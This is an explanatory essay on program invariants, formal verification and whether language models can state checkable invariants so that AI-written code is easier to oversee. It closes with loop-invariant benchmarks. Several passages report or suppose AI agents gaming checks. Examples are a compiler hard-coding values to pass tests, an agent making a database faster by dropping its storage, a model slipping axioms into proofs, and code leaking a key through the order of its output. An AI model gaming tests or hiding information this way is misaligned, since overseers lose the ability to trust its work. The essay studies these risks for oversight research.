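# Can language models state and maintain program invariants, and would that make AI-written software safer to oversee?

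## What an invariant is and how it is checked

A program invariant is a condition on a program's data that holds at every specified point of every run. In a banking program, one invariant is that a transfer between two accounts leaves the total amount of money unchanged. Researchers have used invariants since the late 1960s to prove that code behaves as intended, and tools now check many of these proofs automatically. Writing invariants down is still tedious and takes skill, and most programmers never do it.

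Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, write more code than the people responsible for it can read closely, but they can also write invariants. If a model could state good invariants and keep them true as the code changes, a reviewer might check a few short conditions instead of thousands of lines. How much this would help depends on what the invariants rule out and how they are checked.

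### Kinds of invariant

A program might have two accounts, A holding 100 and B holding 50. A transfer of 30 from A to B leaves them at 70 and 80. Two possible invariants are that the total stays 150 and that no balance is negative. If the program subtracts 30 from A before adding it to B, the total is 120 in between, so the first invariant does not hold at every instant. Whoever writes an invariant therefore also chooses the points where it must hold, and the kinds of invariant differ mainly in where those points are.

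A loop invariant is a statement that is true before a loop starts and after each pass through it. For example, a loop that adds up a list of deposits has the invariant "the running sum equals the total of the deposits read so far". A function's contract consists of a precondition, which callers must ensure before they call the function, and a postcondition, which the function then guarantees. For the transfer, the precondition could be that the amount is at least zero and no more than A's balance, and the postcondition could be that A's balance has gone down and B's has gone up by exactly that amount. A program's specification is the whole set of formal statements that someone checks the program against.

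A class invariant is a condition that every public operation of a data structure must preserve. *Class invariants* (Meyer, 2016) gives the example of an account that stores a list of deposits, a list of withdrawals and a balance, which must equal total deposits minus total withdrawals. An operation cannot update a list and the balance at once, so it may break the condition partway through but must restore it before it ends. Meyer compares this to a shared office kitchen, where people may make a mess while they use it as long as the next person finds it clean. He traces the idea to a 1972 paper by Tony Hoare. Invariants can be much more complex than a sum. *ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an AVL tree, a self-balancing search tree. At every node, smaller values must be to the left and larger values to the right, and the heights of the two subtrees may differ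 by at most one.

Class invariants are harder to rely on than the kitchen example suggests, and most of Meyer's article is about why. An operation may call other code while the invariant is temporarily false, and that code may call back into the object before the invariant is restored. In the accounts program, a fraud check that runs between the subtraction and the addition would find 120 instead of 150. Another part of the program may also hold its own reference to the list of deposits and append 80 to it without updating the balance. The invariant is then false even though every operation of the account preserves it.

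A system-wide invariant covers several processes that run at once. For example, in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) proved that when a producer process adds messages to a buffer and a consumer process removes them, the buffer never holds fewer than 0 messages or more than its capacity. Such a proof must show that each process respects its own conditions and that no step of either process falsifies a condition the other relies on at that moment. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) adds that the conditions must mention how far each process has got. Otherwise, his method could not prove even that x rises by 2 when two processes each add 1 to it and stop.

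### Hoare's loop rule

A loop may run any number of times, so nobody can check it by following each path separately. It can be checked by induction instead. If a condition holds before the loop starts and each pass preserves it, then it holds after any number of passes. Robert Floyd applied this reasoning to flowcharts in 1967, and Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* turned it into a rule about program text in 1969.

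The rule concerns a loop of the form "while B do S", which runs the body S again for as long as the condition B is true. P stands for what holds before the loop, Q for what someone wants to be true after it, and I for the proposed invariant. The notation {I} S {J} means that if I holds before S runs, and S finishes, then J holds afterwards. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, give the rule with three conditions:

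1. P ⇒ I. The invariant is true at the start.
2. {I ∧ B} S {I}. Each pass preserves it: if it holds before the body runs, it holds again after.
3. I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q. It is sufficient at the end: once the loop stops, the invariant implies the result wanted.

If all three conditions hold, so does {P} while B do S {Q}. Hoare's rule for loops contained only the second. The other two came from his separate rules for chaining statements and for replacing a condition with one it implies.

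The example in *Quokka* concerns the claim that a variable x never equals 700. Suppose that x starts at 3 and each pass adds 7:

```
x := 3
while (more input) do
    x := x + 7
assert x ≠ 700
```

The values are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and they go straight from 696 to 703, so the claim is true. The rule gives different results for three candidate invariants.

| Candidate | True at the start? | Preserved by each pass? | Sufficient at the end? |
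|---|---|---|---|
| x is positive | yes | yes | no: 700 is positive |
| x is not 700 | yes | no: 693 + 7 = 700 | yes |
| x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 | yes | yes: adding 7 keeps the remainder | yes: 700 leaves remainder 0 |

The first candidate is true but too weak. The second is true in every run but still fails, because the second condition of the rule covers every state that satisfies the candidate, including 693, which no run reaches. An invariant is inductive if it holds at the start and every step from a state that satisfies it leads to another state that satisfies it. It is strong enough if it rules out enough states to prove the desired property. Only the remainder condition is both inductive and strong enough.

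A true condition that is not inductive on its own can become inductive when joined with other conditions. *Can ChatGPT support software verification?* (Jansen, Richter and Wehrheim, 2023) describes a loop in which j starts at 0 and k starts at n or more. Each pass adds one to j and subtracts one from k, until j reaches n. The claim to prove is that k ≥ 0 at the end. The verifier Frama-C, which tries to prove that code meets its specification for all inputs, did not accept k ≥ 0 alone, because k could be 0 with passes still to come, and another pass would make it negative. Frama-C did accept k ≥ 0 when it was joined with j ≤ n and k ≥ n − j.

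Small errors in an invariant can also make verification fail. The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, gives the example of a loop that counts i up to n. The bound 0 ≤ i is inductive but too weak to show that i ends equal to n. The bound 0 ≤ i < n breaks on the last pass, when i becomes n. The bound 0 ≤ i ≤ n works. When the verifier in the Viper Project's *Loop Invariants* cannot prove that an invariant holds at the start of a loop, it reports "Loop invariant might not be established". The word "might" is accurate because failing to find a proof is different from finding a bug.

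Finding an invariant is usually harder than checking one. Wei and colleagues note that the search is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can succeed on every program. People tend to work backwards from the goal. *Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012) describes the invariants of 21 well-known algorithms as generalised forms of the desired result. Euclid's algorithm, for instance, should end with the greatest common divisor of a and b. Its loop changes two numbers, and the invariant is that their greatest common divisor equals that of a and b. Once the two numbers are equal, either of them is the answer. Finding such an invariant takes some invention, and language models are attractive here because they can make guesses and a verifier can discard the bad ones.

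The rule does not prove that a loop stops. Hoare's guarantee applies "provided that the program successfully terminates". A loop whose body does nothing preserves every invariant and may run forever. Proving that a loop stops requires a separate argument, usually that some quantity shrinks on each pass and cannot fall below zero.

### What the account invariants leave open

A condition can pass every formal test and still describe poorly what people want. Suppose the accounts program's specification is only "no balance is negative". A program that sets every balance to zero satisfies it. Adding "the total stays 150" excludes that program. The first condition is still needed, because the total alone would permit a transfer of 120 out of A that leaves −20 and 170. Together, the two conditions still permit a transfer function that does nothing, or one that moves the 30 from B to A and leaves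 130 and 20. The contract's postcondition, that A goes down by 30 and B goes up by 30, excludes both.

The Dafny guide gives a small example of the same problem. A function should return the absolute value of a number, but its postcondition requires only that the result not be negative, so code that always returns 0 satisfies it. The extreme case is a vacuous specification, which a verifier accepts even though it excludes almost no wrong behaviour. Fidelity is how well a formal statement captures what people wanted. A verifier cannot measure fidelity because it only compares code with the formal statement.

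### Ways of checking

Common methods differ in how many runs they cover and in whether they examine the code itself or a description of it. The method that takes the least effort is a run-time assertion, a line in the program that computes the total and stops the program if it is not 150. Sun and colleagues place such checks at the start and end of every public operation of a data structure. An assertion examines the real program, but only in the runs that take place, so it may not catch an error until the program is running at a customer's bank. Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* describes a variant at Amazon's cloud division, where a tool called PObserve, built in 2023, compares the logs of a running system with the behaviour that its formal design permits.

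Random testing runs the program on many generated inputs and checks the condition each time. Fuzzers work this way, and often steer their inputs towards code they have not yet run. Random testing can miss bugs that appear only on inputs chance is unlikely to produce. Amazon's storage engineers give an example in their slides for *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key value Storage Node*. Their store takes 64-bit keys, so a test that stores values under random keys and then looks up random keys has almost no chance of asking for one that is there. The engineers have to bias the generator towards keys already in use. In 1969, Hoare complained about programmers who try a reasonable variety of cases and then believe that the program always works. Daikon, a tool that guesses invariants from observed runs, is open to the same objection.

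A model checker explores the reachable states of a system's model and looks for one that breaks a stated condition. It is most useful where several things happen at once. For example, suppose account A holds 100 and two transfers of 80 leave it at the same moment. If each transfer checks the balance before either subtracts, both checks pass and A ends at −60, although the total is still 150. Testers could run the program for months without hitting that order of events, whereas a model checker can try every order. However, it checks only the model, which usually has few accounts and processes, and the code may differ from the model. Brooker and Desai report that the team behind the storage service S3 used this method, with a language called P, to check a new protocol before S3 began to guarantee that a read returns the latest write. The team removed several design errors early in development.

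Automatic verifiers such as Dafny, Verus and UAutomizer check code for all inputs. They turn the program and its annotations into logical formulas, which they pass to a solver. Wei and colleagues list three possible results: proved, refuted and inconclusive, often because of a timeout. To stay fast, Dafny analyses each function separately, using only the contracts of the other functions it calls. If the contract of the absolute-value function guarantees only that the result is non-negative, Dafny cannot prove that the result for 3 is 3, even if the function's code is correct. Somebody therefore has to write good contracts, and usually the loop invariants as well, although UAutomizer also searches for loop invariants itself.

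Proof assistants, such as Lean, can handle statements that automatic solvers cannot. A person or a program supplies the proof, and a small core component called the kernel checks every step. This takes labour, which Brooker and Desai describe as worthwhile at critical security boundaries, such as the one between a customer's virtual machine and the computer that hosts it. Faster code can also justify the labour. An AWS team used the proof assistant HOL Light to verify optimised code for RSA encryption, and the optimisations raised throughput by up to 94 percent on one processor.

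Large projects mix these methods. AWS wrote a version of Cedar, its language for access permissions, in Dafny and proved security properties of that version. It then tested the production version, written in Rust, against the Dafny one. The proof covers only the Dafny version, so the evidence that the production version has the same properties depends on the tests.

### What a proof takes on trust

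Even a proof for all inputs can be relied on only if the verifier, the model of the machine, the compiler and any unproved assumptions are correct. Together these make up the proof's trusted base.

The loop with x shows how one of these can fail. The argument about remainders treated x as a whole number of unlimited size. Hoare listed three things a computer may do when a sum exceeds its largest number: stop, stay at the largest number, or wrap around to zero and carry on. Suppose x occupies 32 bits and wraps around. Because 2³² is not a multiple of 7, the first wrap changes the remainder from 3 to 6. Later wraps change it again, and after about 3.7 billion passes x equals 700, so the proof, which is valid for unlimited integers, does not hold for that machine.

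Compilers raise a similar problem. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a proof about a program requires trust only in the kernel, but anyone who applies the conclusion to the compiled program must also trust the compiler. The software that searches for proofs doesn't need to be trusted, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. In principle, a language model can do this search instead, and its mistakes would waste time but not make the result unsound.

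Lean's reference manual is more cautious and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, together with deliberate attempts to mislead. Lean code can perform arbitrary actions while it builds, and an attacker could use Lean's flexibility to change how it interprets a theorem. For high-risk cases, the manual recommends that someone write the theorem separately in a trusted environment, build the submitted proof in a sandbox, and use a tool to confirm that the proof establishes that theorem. This process still assumes that the logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, that the tool and the sandbox work, and that the person who wrote the theorem made no mistake.

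A second checker reduces the dependence on the kernel, because a false proof that exploits a bug in one would also have to pass the other. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker written in Lean itself. It can check all of mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the kernel. Adding checkers does not help when a theorem is valid but means something other than its reader thinks.

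### Safety and liveness

Invariants address safety properties, one of two kinds of property that people want from programs. In 1977, Lamport distinguished these from liveness properties. A safety property requires that something will not happen, such as a balance becoming negative, while a liveness property requires that something must happen, such as every accepted transfer eventually arriving. A finite log can prove that a run broke a safety property, because the violation occurs at a definite step, but it cannot prove that a transfer will never arrive, because the transfer may still arrive after the log ends.

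In his retrospective, Lamport recalls Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider's 1985 result that every correctness property of a single run is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. He also notes that an invariant can state every safety property, provided that someone first gives the program suitable extra variables. Invariants can help prove a liveness property but cannot prove one on their own. For example, a bank program that refuses every transfer always satisfies both account invariants. Some failures do not fit well into this division. Brooker and Desai describe overloaded systems that stay stuck after the load has returned to normal, which AWS studies by simulation.

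In AI safety, the word "safety" concerns whether an AI system, or the software it writes, harms people or escapes their control. Lamport's term does not imply harm, because the bad thing that must never happen is whatever the author of the formula chose to exclude. For example, a thief who moves 30 from A to B without permission still leaves the total at 150 and both balances above zero.

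## When a stated invariant would count as a commitment

A coding agent can write "no balance is ever negative" at the top of an accounting program whether or not it is true. The line helps an overseer only if it is a checkable commitment, meaning a statement about the code that someone other than its author can test, both now and after later changes. In theory, an overseer could get such commitments even from an untrusted author, because invariants are hard to find but a machine can often check one that has been proposed.

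### Finding is harder than checking

Shoham (2018) proved in *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants* that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a suitable invariant exists in a simple language, even if the program and the desired property are also written in it. Conditions in this language compare sums of whole-number variables, such as x + 2y ≤ 7, and join the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". But once someone proposes a candidate invariant, the three conditions of Hoare's rule are statements of the same arithmetic, and known algorithms can always decide whether they hold, given enough time.

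The search can also be infeasible in finite systems. Feldman, Immerman and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference*, studied programs whose variables are all either true or false. They considered search algorithms that cannot read the program and can only query whether a condition β holds after a step if a condition α holds before it. In the worst case, any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even with unlimited computing power.

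One of their examples resembles the loop with x. An n-bit number starts at zero and grows only by even amounts. Its bits must never all be ones, and they never are, because the number stays even. The program may store the bits in any of n rotations, so the invariant must identify the lowest bit in each. For 64 bits, an algorithm that excludes bad states one at a time must exclude more than nine quintillion odd numbers for each rotation. An algorithm that generalises well from each bad state needs about n² questions, or 4,096. Feldman and colleagues note that people often call finding an invariant the "Eureka!" step.

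Their limit on questions does not apply to a language model, because a model can read the program, but another of their results does. Deciding whether a reasonably short invariant exists is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which most theorists believe is harder than the class of problems that solvers for true-or-false formulas handle. So no person or machine is likely to find invariants efficiently for every program, although the programs people write may be much easier than the worst case.

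Checking also has limits. Padon, Immerman and colleagues, in *Decidability of inferring inductive invariants*, describe a common practice in which people often have to find the invariant and a decision procedure checks it. The procedure works only if the invariant is written in a suitable logic. *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) reports that checking is decidable in one restricted fragment but becomes undecidable when conditions can have the form "for every … there is a …". An example of that form is "for every transfer there is a log entry"; "no two accounts share a number" avoids it.

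The remedy is to ask the author for a proof as well as an invariant. Adam Chlipala argues in *Rewrite all the code all the time* that a proof assistant such as Lean should be able to verify any correct program if someone writes the proof, and that a finished proof is easy to check. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is much harder to find than to recognise. They add that a checker can consist of a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people need to understand only the checker, not how the proof works.

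### Proof-carrying code and design by contract

In 1997, Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, built a security mechanism on this difference. A computer receives machine code from a source it has no reason to trust and must decide whether to run it. The procedure has five steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations that foreign code may perform and the conditions that must hold when it starts and when it returns.
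2. The author writes the code and marks its loops with invariants.
3. The author computes a formula from the code, the invariants and the policy. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
4. The author proves the formula and sends the proof with the code.
5. The receiver computes the formula again from the code that arrived, checks the proof, and then runs the code without further checks.

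The receiver has to trust its own policy, the program that computes the formula, and the checker, but not the author, the invariants or the software that found the proof. If the author supplies a false invariant, the formula is false and has no valid proof. If someone tampers with the code in transit, either the check fails or the altered code is still safe.

The scheme also gave programmers a reason to take part, because their code could run faster. Operating systems let applications install small filters that pick out the network packets they want. To keep these filters safe, systems commonly required them to be written in a restricted language and interpreted. Necula's filters, written in machine-level code with proofs attached, ran ten times faster than the interpreted ones.

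His main example is a function that adds up the numbers in a list. Its loop invariant is that one register holds a list of the right type and another holds an integer. The proof establishes that the function reads only valid memory and that, if it finishes, it returns an integer. A function that ignores the list and returns 0 would also pass. This is acceptable for a receiver that wants only to protect its memory, but a bank would need a much stronger policy.

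The hard part was producing the proofs. Necula and Lee, in earlier work on the same idea, called this the main practical difficulty, and Necula wrote that finding strong enough loop invariants was very difficult in general. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that the operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and that its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Advocates of AI-written proofs want language models to do this work, which Necula assigned to the untrusted author.

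In the 1980s, Bertrand Meyer's language Eiffel had already made preconditions, postconditions and class invariants part of the program, a method he called design by contract. The conditions divide responsibility between the caller and the function, as in a business contract. The caller is at fault if it requests a transfer of 120 when A holds 100, and the function is at fault if a transfer of 30 leaves A with 75 instead of 70. Eiffel usually enforced contracts with run-time checks, which the programmers who wrote the contracts could switch off. That is reasonable among colleagues who want to find bugs, but it would not bind an untrusted author.

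### Five conditions

Necula's arrangement suggests five conditions that a stated invariant must meet before an overseer can treat it as a commitment.

To count as a commitment, a stated invariant must be precise. "The program handles transfers safely" is so vague that its author can always claim to have kept it. Structured English only partly solves this. In one requirement format that Chlipala describes, capitalised keywords such as WHILE, WHEN and SHALL have exact meanings, but the phrases between them are ordinary English, which a code generator can misread by accident or on purpose.

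A stated invariant would count as a commitment only if something its author does not control checks it. An agent that can edit the tests can make them pass without fixing the code. Even an agent that can only read the tests may fit its code to them. De Moura (2026) writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a C compiler built by AI agents hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite.

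To count as a commitment, a stated invariant must rule out the behaviour people fear. In proof-carrying code, the receiver chooses the policy, so the code's author cannot pick an easy one. If the author also writes the specification, it may be vacuous, and the code can then pass the check without anyone being protected. The same can happen when people leave a requirement out of a specification. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The resulting database was useless but passed every test.

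A stated invariant counts as a commitment only if it is about the code that runs. In Necula's proof-carrying code, the receiver computes the formula to be proved from the machine code it is about to execute. A language model that has to verify a tangled function may instead write a simpler version and prove that one correct. The proof is then valid, but the program still contains any bugs from the tangled parts of the original.

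Finally, a stated invariant must persist when the code changes. Otherwise it describes an old version, as many requirements documents do. Lorica gives the example of lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean. AI agents repeatedly rewrote it for speed, and after each change Lean rechecked the proof that decompression returns the original data. A change that broke the proof could not go in until the proof worked again. The invariant also needs protection, because an agent allowed to edit the specification can keep every proof valid by weakening what has to be proved.

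None of the five conditions requires a proof. A run-time assertion that the total is 150 can meet them all if the agent cannot remove it.

### Replacing code review with specifications

Chlipala makes the most ambitious case for such commitments. He expects the cost of reimplementing large programs to fall to that of a software subscription. Organisations could then regenerate all their code whenever a new security concern or a better algorithm appeared, and code would become disposable, as assembly language mostly is now. People would be the bottleneck if they had to audit each new version, so he wants them to maintain a formal specification instead, with a machine-checked proof that each version meets it.

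In *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, Chlipala offers a test of whether a specification is good enough. A company should imagine that its biggest competitor can write any program that meets the specification. The two account invariants fail this test because the competitor could satisfy them with a transfer function that does nothing. Chlipala models the workflow on the database language SQL, in which a programmer states which records they want and the database generates a plan for fetching them. Teams keep the query under version control and discard the plan.

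Many requirements are hard to state as invariants. Programmers often discover what they need while writing the code, and they cannot easily say how to trade speed against security or reliability before they know the design. AI research code is a hard case because its correctness can depend on numerical stability or on oddities in the data that nobody predicted. Some AI safety researchers conclude that deciding whether such code does what its users intended takes judgement, and that experts must still read the most important parts. Security is also hard to specify because, as *How to solve secure program synthesis* points out, no mathematical definition separates secure from insecure programs until someone decides which of a program's functions the user wants.

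Chlipala concedes that security, privacy, ease of maintenance and usability are especially easy to misspecify. He expects teams to find and correct such mistakes in testing or in use, as they do with code today. That is a sensible way to improve a specification, but the first version is likely to have gaps that an untrusted author could exploit. He also argues that mistakes in an internal component's specification come to light when the proof of the whole system fails. That works for internal components, but the top-level specification has no larger proof above it, so people have to find its mistakes some other way.

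Third, he predicts that businesses will simplify the activities they automate, which would make exact requirements easier to collect. Banking has partly done this already, since a ledger has exact rules, but a research project whose requirements change with each result has not. Critics who want humans to keep reading code accept that a machine can check code against a formal specification, so the dispute is largely about how much important software will ever have one.

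Regeneration can also cause problems for existing users who depend on behaviour that isn't in the specification. For example, a customer's script might work only because the bank lists the oldest payment first. Chlipala's answer for now is that undocumented features are bad and that automation may help to avoid them. This does little for a customer who already relies on one, but it shows the purpose of a commitment, which is to establish that users can rely on whatever is in the specification and should not rely on anything else.

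### Whether a proof can be gamed

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues that human review can miss serious flaws. Heartbleed, a single bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, survived two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of users. AI now produces code far faster than people can inspect it, and an attacker who poisoned a model's training data could plant subtle flaws in many systems at once, designed to pass known tests. "A proof cannot be gamed," de Moura writes, because it covers every input. He also wants the verifier to be open source and independent of the company that sells the AI, since a vendor that supplied both would have a conflict of interest.

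People who write proofs for a living have objected that provers were not designed to withstand an adversary. A model under pressure to get a proof accepted might slip in an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof, or exploit features that let users extend the prover. With a "trust tag", for instance, a user can make the proof assistant ACL2 accept that 1 + 1 = 3. The model might also find a bug that lets it prove a false statement, from which every other statement follows.

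The kernel de Moura wants has only a few thousand lines. Slides from Lean (2026) list independent versions written in C++, Rust and Lean, and describe a public site where anyone can submit another. Together with the precautions in Lean's manual, these measures make forgery much harder. But someone has to use those precautions, and a user who only checks that there are no error messages gets less protection.

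The choice of theorem remains a weak point. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library rewritten by an AI. The new code passes every test, but its running time varies with the secret key, so an attacker who measures the time could learn the key. De Moura's specification requires a proof that the running time is constant, which would expose the flaw. Without that requirement, the same library could have come with a valid proof that it encrypts correctly. His claim is therefore right about inputs, but an author can still game the choice of what to prove. On this basis, Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, would have the verifier check the answer and a human check the question.

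De Moura also argues that proofs found by push-button solvers often break when the solver is updated or when someone rewords a specification without changing its meaning. If so, such proofs would do badly on persistence. He has a stake in this comparison, since his essay promotes Lean, but he also knows such solvers well because he created Z3, a widely used one.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues go beyond software and propose that safety-critical AI systems should carry quantitative guarantees. In their scheme, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. Without a world model, a verifier can only relate a program's inputs to its outputs, as in "a request to move 30 lowers A by 30". It needs the model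 to check claims about outcomes, such as "no customer loses money to fraud".

One scale for specifications runs from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. The two account invariants would probably be at level 3, which is for limited properties that people write by hand. Level 5 is for specifications that an AI assembles entirely from parts that people have audited.

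For ordinary software, the world model can be small. When the task is to translate a program from one language to another, it consists of the permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Max Tegmark, one of the co-authors, calls this "vericoding" in *Provably Safe AI*. A person writes the formal specification, an AI writes the program and its proof, and a small checker accepts or rejects them. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose replacing old, insecure software with verified versions, for which an AI would infer the intended function from the existing code. That is riskier because old code contains mistakes as well as intended behavior. If a bank's old program let balances go negative, the AI would have to guess whether this was a bug or an intended overdraft feature. Dalrymple and colleagues propose involving the people affected when the AI drafts the specification.

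Critics doubt that anyone can model the wider world well enough for strong guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that a guarantee can account for uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls quickly, and an error rate of one in a thousand leaves a guarantee of only 37 percent after a thousand steps. Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This reply seems weaker, because the AI would need to foresee only one way to cause harm, while a guarantee has to cover all of them.

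Their last reply is more convincing. Every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a written model lets other people see and challenge those assumptions. They expect regulators and the public to debate specifications, and rival parties to verify each other's systems with little trust, much as inspections made some nuclear treaties possible. De Moura makes a similar point about software for medical devices and voting, where a specification contains value judgements as well as logic. Publishing the specification lets people see those judgements, though it doesn't settle who should make them.

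### What an invariant on code cannot cover

An invariant on the accounts program constrains only that program. The agent that wrote the program may also have passwords and network access, and it could copy the customer database while its code satisfies every condition. Permissions, sandboxes and monitoring have to guard against that. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a scheme in which a verifier would approve every output before it could affect the world. This would require a specification and a world model for each kind of action, and most actions are harder to specify than a transfer.

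A proof also doesn't show why an agent wrote the code. Necula's method is attractive because it works whatever the author's motives are, but this also means that a valid proof is no evidence of good motives. An agent with bad intentions can choose whichever program serves them best among those that meet the specification. Suppose the specification lets the program list accounts in any order. Chlipala recommends this kind of freedom because it allows faster data structures. But there are more than 2¹²⁸ ways to order 35 accounts, so a single list could leak a 128-bit encryption key to anyone who knew how the order encoded it. Chlipala acknowledges that such freedom can create security holes, and suggests removing it from the top-level specification where that is a concern.

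Proving properties of the model's own neural network would be a more direct way to examine its motives, but *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* dismisses this as unworkable. In one attempt, on toy versions of the networks behind language models, the computation needed for a proof grew almost with the cube of the network's width. The essay judges that real models would require far too much computation.

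A proof also can't check requirements that nobody stated, though the work of proving can uncover some of them. De Moura observes that a wrong assumption shows up as a step that nobody can prove. For example, a transfer function might read both balances before it writes either. If A holds 100 and someone transfers 30 from A to A, the function writes 70 and then 130, and the bank has created 30. An attempt to prove that the total never changes would fail on this case and force the author to deal with it. But the attempt would not uncover a requirement that A's owner agree to the transfer.

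## Benchmarks and training experiments on loop invariants

In Necula's scheme, the untrusted author of the code had to find the loop invariants. Since 2023, researchers have measured how well language models can find them. In most of the experiments, a benchmark supplies a program and a property to prove, the model proposes a loop invariant, and a verifier checks it. Because the model doesn't choose the property, the scores measure how well models find invariants but provide little evidence about whether they can choose what a program should guarantee.

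### Agreement with Daikon

Pei, Bieber and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind, without a verifier, in *Can Large Language Models Reason about Program Invariants?* (2023). They took models trained on source code and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on examples of one task, to predict the invariants that Daikon reports. Unlike Daikon, which uses data from a program's runs, the models were given only the program's text. They did best when they went through the program in order and wrote down the invariants at each point before moving on. Their predictions were then about as good as those of a tool that used data from five runs.

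Agreement with Daikon doesn't show that an invariant is true. If every transfer in the observed runs moves between 10 and 50, Daikon may report that no transfer exceeds 50, and a model that predicts the same thing gets credit even if the program allows larger transfers. Wei, Suresh and colleagues pointed out in *INVBENCH* (2025), the first version of their *Quokka* study, that the scoring can also reject true answers. If Daikon reports a ≥ 1 for a whole number a and the model answers a > 0, the comparison counts the model as wrong, although the two are equivalent.

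Agreement doesn't show that an invariant is useful either. In the earlier loop, where x must never equal 700, Daikon could easily report that x is positive, which is true but too weak to rule out 700. A model could score well by predicting many conditions like this.

### How Quokka tests a proposal

Wei and colleagues replaced the comparison with two queries to a verifier. *INVBENCH* covered 226 programs and seven models, and the 2026 revision of *Quokka* covers 866 programs and nine models. The programs are written in C and come from SV-COMP, a competition for verification tools. The test has five steps:

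1. The model receives a program with numbered lines and a list of points where it may place a loop invariant. It picks one point and writes one condition.
2. A syntax check rejects any condition that would change the program's data, such as one containing "a += 1".
3. In the correctness check, the verifier UAutomizer tries to prove that the condition holds whenever a run reaches that point.
4. In the sufficiency check, which runs at the same time, UAutomizer tries to prove the target property but considers only runs in which the condition holds.
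5. The target counts as proved only if both checks succeed.

A model could pass the sufficiency check alone by proposing "0 = 1". No run satisfies that condition, so the verifier would have no runs left to consider and would accept any target. The correctness check prevents this. If it succeeds, the condition excludes no real run, so the sufficiency check has covered every run of the program. Refuting the target takes only the sufficiency check. Any run it finds that breaks the target is also a run of the original program, so the target is false whether or not the proposed condition is true.

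The correctness check is looser than Hoare's rule, because UAutomizer may add its own conditions to prove a proposal that isn't inductive by itself. "x is not 700" would pass both checks if UAutomizer could prove it unaided, but the proposal wouldn't help, because checking its correctness would be the original problem again. Wei and colleagues therefore also measure whether a proposal makes verification faster than UAutomizer alone, including the time the model takes to answer.

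### What models add to a strong solver

GPT-5.2, one of the three best models in the revised study, produced 710 verified invariants for the 866 programs. With a 60-second limit, its invariants led to proofs or refutations for 681 programs, but UAutomizer alone could settle all but 21 of these in the same time. With a 500-second limit, the invariants led to proofs or refutations for 710 programs, and UAutomizer alone could settle all but one of these.

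This is partly because Wei and colleagues wanted to measure speed, so they chose mainly programs that UAutomizer can solve given enough time. That leaves almost no new proofs to find at 500 seconds. The result shows that GPT-5.2 seldom makes a decisive difference on problems a strong solver can already handle, but it provides little evidence about problems the solver can't.

Better evidence on those comes from LEMUR, a system that Wu, Barrett and Narodytska presented in 2024. It prompts a model for several candidate invariants at several places in the program, checks them with UAutomizer, and backtracks when they fail. Wu and colleagues tested it on 47 programs chosen because UAutomizer could not solve them in ten minutes. LEMUR solved 19 within the same time limit. To see whether the set was unusual, Wei and colleagues drew 50 programs at random from those that UAutomizer had failed to solve,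 and LEMUR solved 12. Models can therefore find some invariants that a leading solver misses, though most of the hard programs remained unsolved.

Quokka's simpler procedure does better than LEMUR on the larger set, where it solved 353 programs that LEMUR did not. More than a third of these contain several loops. LEMUR has many more places and combinations to try in such programs, whereas Quokka has the model choose one condition at one point. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-5.2's total from 710 verified invariants to 764. Instructing the model to reason step by step lowered the total to 639, possibly because the longer answers took more time without improving the invariants.

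In about 90 percent of GPT-5.2's failures, the verifier ran out of time instead of refuting the proposed invariant. Wei and colleagues read 50 of these timeouts to find out why. In 38 percent of them, the model had more or less restated the goal. For example, one program adds 1, 2, 3 and so on to x while y counts the passes, and the goal is to prove that y² − 2x + y = 0. The model proposed x = y(y + 1)/2, which is the same equation rearranged, so the solver still had just as much to prove.

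Another 18 percent were true but trivial. In a program that sums fifth powers, the model proposed that two counters are always equal. Both start at zero and rise by one on each pass, so a person can see this at once, but the solver could not prove it in time. Some of the failures are therefore due to the solver. Only 14 percent of the proposals were wrong. The models could usually produce a true statement about the loop, but they had more trouble finding an intermediate statement that made the proof easier, which is the "Eureka!" step that Feldman and colleagues describe.

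### Perfect scores on small loops

Results on older benchmarks look much better. Code2Inv, a 2018 system that learned to propose invariants by trial and error, solved 92 of the 133 small C programs in its test set, which is also called Code2Inv. On the same set, ESBMC, a model checker that uses no learning, solved 68, and LEMUR with GPT-4 solved 107. Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Loop Invariant Generation*, solved all 133 with each of o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, three OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering.

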